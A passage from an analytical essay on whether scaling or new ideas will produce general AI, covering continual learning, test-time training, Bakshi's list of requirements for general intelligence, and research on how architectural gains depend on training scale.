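LeCun's position is the least tested, because none of these results involves physical work. METR found that time horizons are much shorter for using a computer by sight than for mathematics and software. This fits LeCun's view that language models understand the visible world poorly, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that companies have trained their models more on code.

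Critics of reinforcement learning have some direct evidence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning brought large gains in the subjects it covered, but the gains were inconsistent and often vanished in other subjects. If that holds for the newest models, companies would have to train them separately for each kind of work, which would produce a wide collection of skills instead of a general ability to learn.

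### Learning that lasts

Another candidate for the missing ingredient is *continual learning*, meaning lasting change from experience. Companies normally freeze a language model's weights after training, so a customer's correction on Monday doesn't change them. The model can use the correction on Tuesday only if the harness saved it.

Continual learning is a different requirement from iteration. A system could think for hours about every task and still know no more after a hundred days than when it started, and a system that never revises a draft could still get better every day.

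Bakshi accepts that agents now routinely keep information between conversations, but describes their memories as "external retrieval stores appended to a frozen forward pass". He thinks the missing ability is to revise what the weights have learned as new evidence arrives.

It may not matter whether a model learns by changing its weights or by keeping notes. A model that reads in a note that a client wants invoices in euros will behave much like one that learned this in training. The theorem of Qiao and colleagues also implies that a fixed network with an external memory can carry out any computation, including a learning procedure. On ARC-AGI-3, models learned the rules of new games by keeping a record of what had happened, apparently without changing their weights.

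Notes work less well when there is a lot to remember. Suppose an agent does ten tasks a day and writes as much per task as Inkling 2 Mini, about 152,000 tokens. If it saves 1,000 tokens of notes each evening, it keeps less than 0.1% of what it wrote, and it has to choose what to keep before knowing what will be useful. Storing everything in a searchable archive avoids that choice, but the agent then has to recognize when to search it.

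Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Transformer recounts how researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of rules. The rules left out any expertise the doctors couldn't explain. An agent's notes may have the same limitation, whereas training on thousands of cases can teach a network distinctions that nobody has written down.

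But changing the weights also has drawbacks. A network that trains on new material can lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. False information is harder to find and remove from the weights than from notes, and a company with millions of customers would need to store separate weight changes for each of them. Developers might therefore prefer notes even if the model would learn more through changes to its weights.

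*Test-time training* is a limited way to learn in the weights during a task. On an ARC puzzle, a system can turn the three worked examples into many more by rotating the grids and swapping their colours. It then hides one output at a time, predicts it, measures the error and adjusts the weights. In the simplest version, each adjustment is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

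θ stands for the weights, L for the error on the examples and η for the step size. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. After many steps, the system answers the test question. NVARC and CompressARC learned ARC puzzles in broadly this way.

Learning like this doesn't have to take much compute. Training usually takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters could train on 10,000 tokens ten times using about 6 × 10^16 FLOPs, or about one minute of computation at Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

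Test-time training becomes continual learning only if the system keeps what it learned. CompressARC, for example, starts from random weights on every puzzle, so solving 100 of them doesn't help it with the next. A system that kept its changes would have to avoid forgetting what it learned earlier, and it would need another source of feedback for tasks without worked examples.

Frontier models have since scored far higher than NVARC on the same benchmark, so solving short puzzles doesn't seem to require updating a model's weights during the task, though a job that lasts months might. A good test would be to give two agents the same unfamiliar job, let both keep notes but only one update its weights, and compare them with a newly hired person after six months.

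Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, offers indirect evidence that AI companies don't expect to have systems that learn on the job as people do any time soon. They pay for training on particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which he argues would make little sense if they were close to having such a system. But even with one, it could be worthwhile to teach a common skill once and copy it to every customer, and companies also want products to sell in the meantime.

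In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data during training. He suspects that developers have mostly given them more and better data. People can learn from far less. Florida, for example, requires learner drivers to practise for 50 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a 16-year-old has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo drove many of those miles as a commercial service, not because its system needed the practice.

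Learning during training also differs from learning during a task. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people typically need, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read.

### Twenty-three requirements

Bakshi concludes that neither a single change of architecture nor scaling alone can produce AGI. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, including causal reasoning, a body, the transmission of culture and the ability to take part in institutions. Drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, he argues that these requirements belong to different levels of description, so none reduces to another.

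The argument rests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work on why economics or psychology can't be reduced to physics. Many different physical objects can serve as money, for example, so no physical property corresponds to being money. Even so, one cause can affect several levels. Better food in childhood can improve both health and later earnings, although medicine and economics are separate sciences. Similarly, one training run might improve both causal reasoning and knowledge of institutions. Bakshi shows at most that success on one requirement doesn't guarantee success on another.

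He is also unsure whether everything on the list is necessary. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and he concedes that the case for requiring a body or social intelligence is weaker than the case for causal reasoning. He leaves open whether a general system must keep learning throughout its existence.

Models have now nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2, which weakens Bakshi's main example. He describes how models did well on ARC-AGI-1 but then scored at most about 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and he takes this as evidence that compute can master a fixed test without closing the underlying gap. Scores dropped again on ARC-AGI-3 and recovered within months. A series of short-lived failures is poor evidence of a permanent barrier, though Bakshi is still right that mastering these tests doesn't establish general intelligence.

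Bakshi makes five predictions and specifies what would refute each. One is that progress in connecting words to the things they refer to won't carry over to causal reasoning. He would abandon this prediction if scores on the two skills correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of frontier models. But the scores could correlate because the best-funded companies train their models for both skills, even if neither skill helps the other. A better test would be to train one model on only one of the skills and see whether the other improved.

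### When the gain from a new design depends on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows why it may be impossible to measure the separate contributions of architecture and scale for the most important change so far.

An earlier study estimated that reaching a given performance in 2023 took about 22,000 times less training compute than it would have with the methods of 2012. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this reduction by removing innovations from a small transformer. Most of the innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9, while multiplying their separate reductions would give 21.7.

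They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and some of it is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get the avoidable part down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. But the improvements to the transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

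Suppose the avoidable loss falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$ for an LSTM trained with compute C, and $C^{-\beta}$ for a transformer. The factor by which the transformer reduces the compute needed to match that LSTM is then proportional to

$$C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If α is 0.06 and β is 0.09, the exponent is one third, so training the LSTM with 1,000 times more compute makes the saving ten times as large.

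Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for training compute in 2023. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text would reduce it by a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations would reduce it by 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, which accounts for most of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale.

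This is a long extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the exponents would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort on scaling transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The finding that the gap widens with scale is better supported than the factor of 352.

If the gap does widen, asking what share of progress came from architecture has no single answer. Suppose two designs get these scores on some test:

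| | Small training budget | Large training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 10 | 30 |
| New architecture | 15 | 60 |

A developer who changes the architecture first gains 5 points from that and then 45 from the larger budget. One who increases the budget first gains 20 points and then 30 from the new architecture. Both end up at 60, but the first would attribute 90% of the improvement to scale and the second only 40%. Neither is wrong, because 25 of the 50 points appear only when a developer makes both changes.

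The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. Its methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

The contributions of training data and model design may be easier to separate. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined seven model designs from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of training text from the same years. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The sum of a separate effect for each design and each collection explained 88% of the differences in score, so the benefit of better data depended little on the design.

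Even these gains overlap. If they were independent, savings of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44 times, but replacing both the design and the data saved only about 15 times. The experiment also began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it didn't measure the switch to transformers, the change that mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' results. And it used small models, for which careful data selection may matter more than for large ones.

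Better data requires neither a new architecture nor a larger training run, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. The Dwarkesh Podcast experimenters add that many changes to the model were useful mainly because they kept large training runs from breaking down, which made more scale possible.

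Gains that depend on scale also make new architectures hard to judge. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could do worse than existing ones in small experiments but outperform them at a larger scale. Results from a small version of LeCun's world model, or any other new design, would therefore be weak evidence for or against it. Researchers can learn more by training each design at several sizes and comparing how quickly it improves. But the largest of those runs could cost as much as training a frontier model, so finding a new architecture may also require scale.
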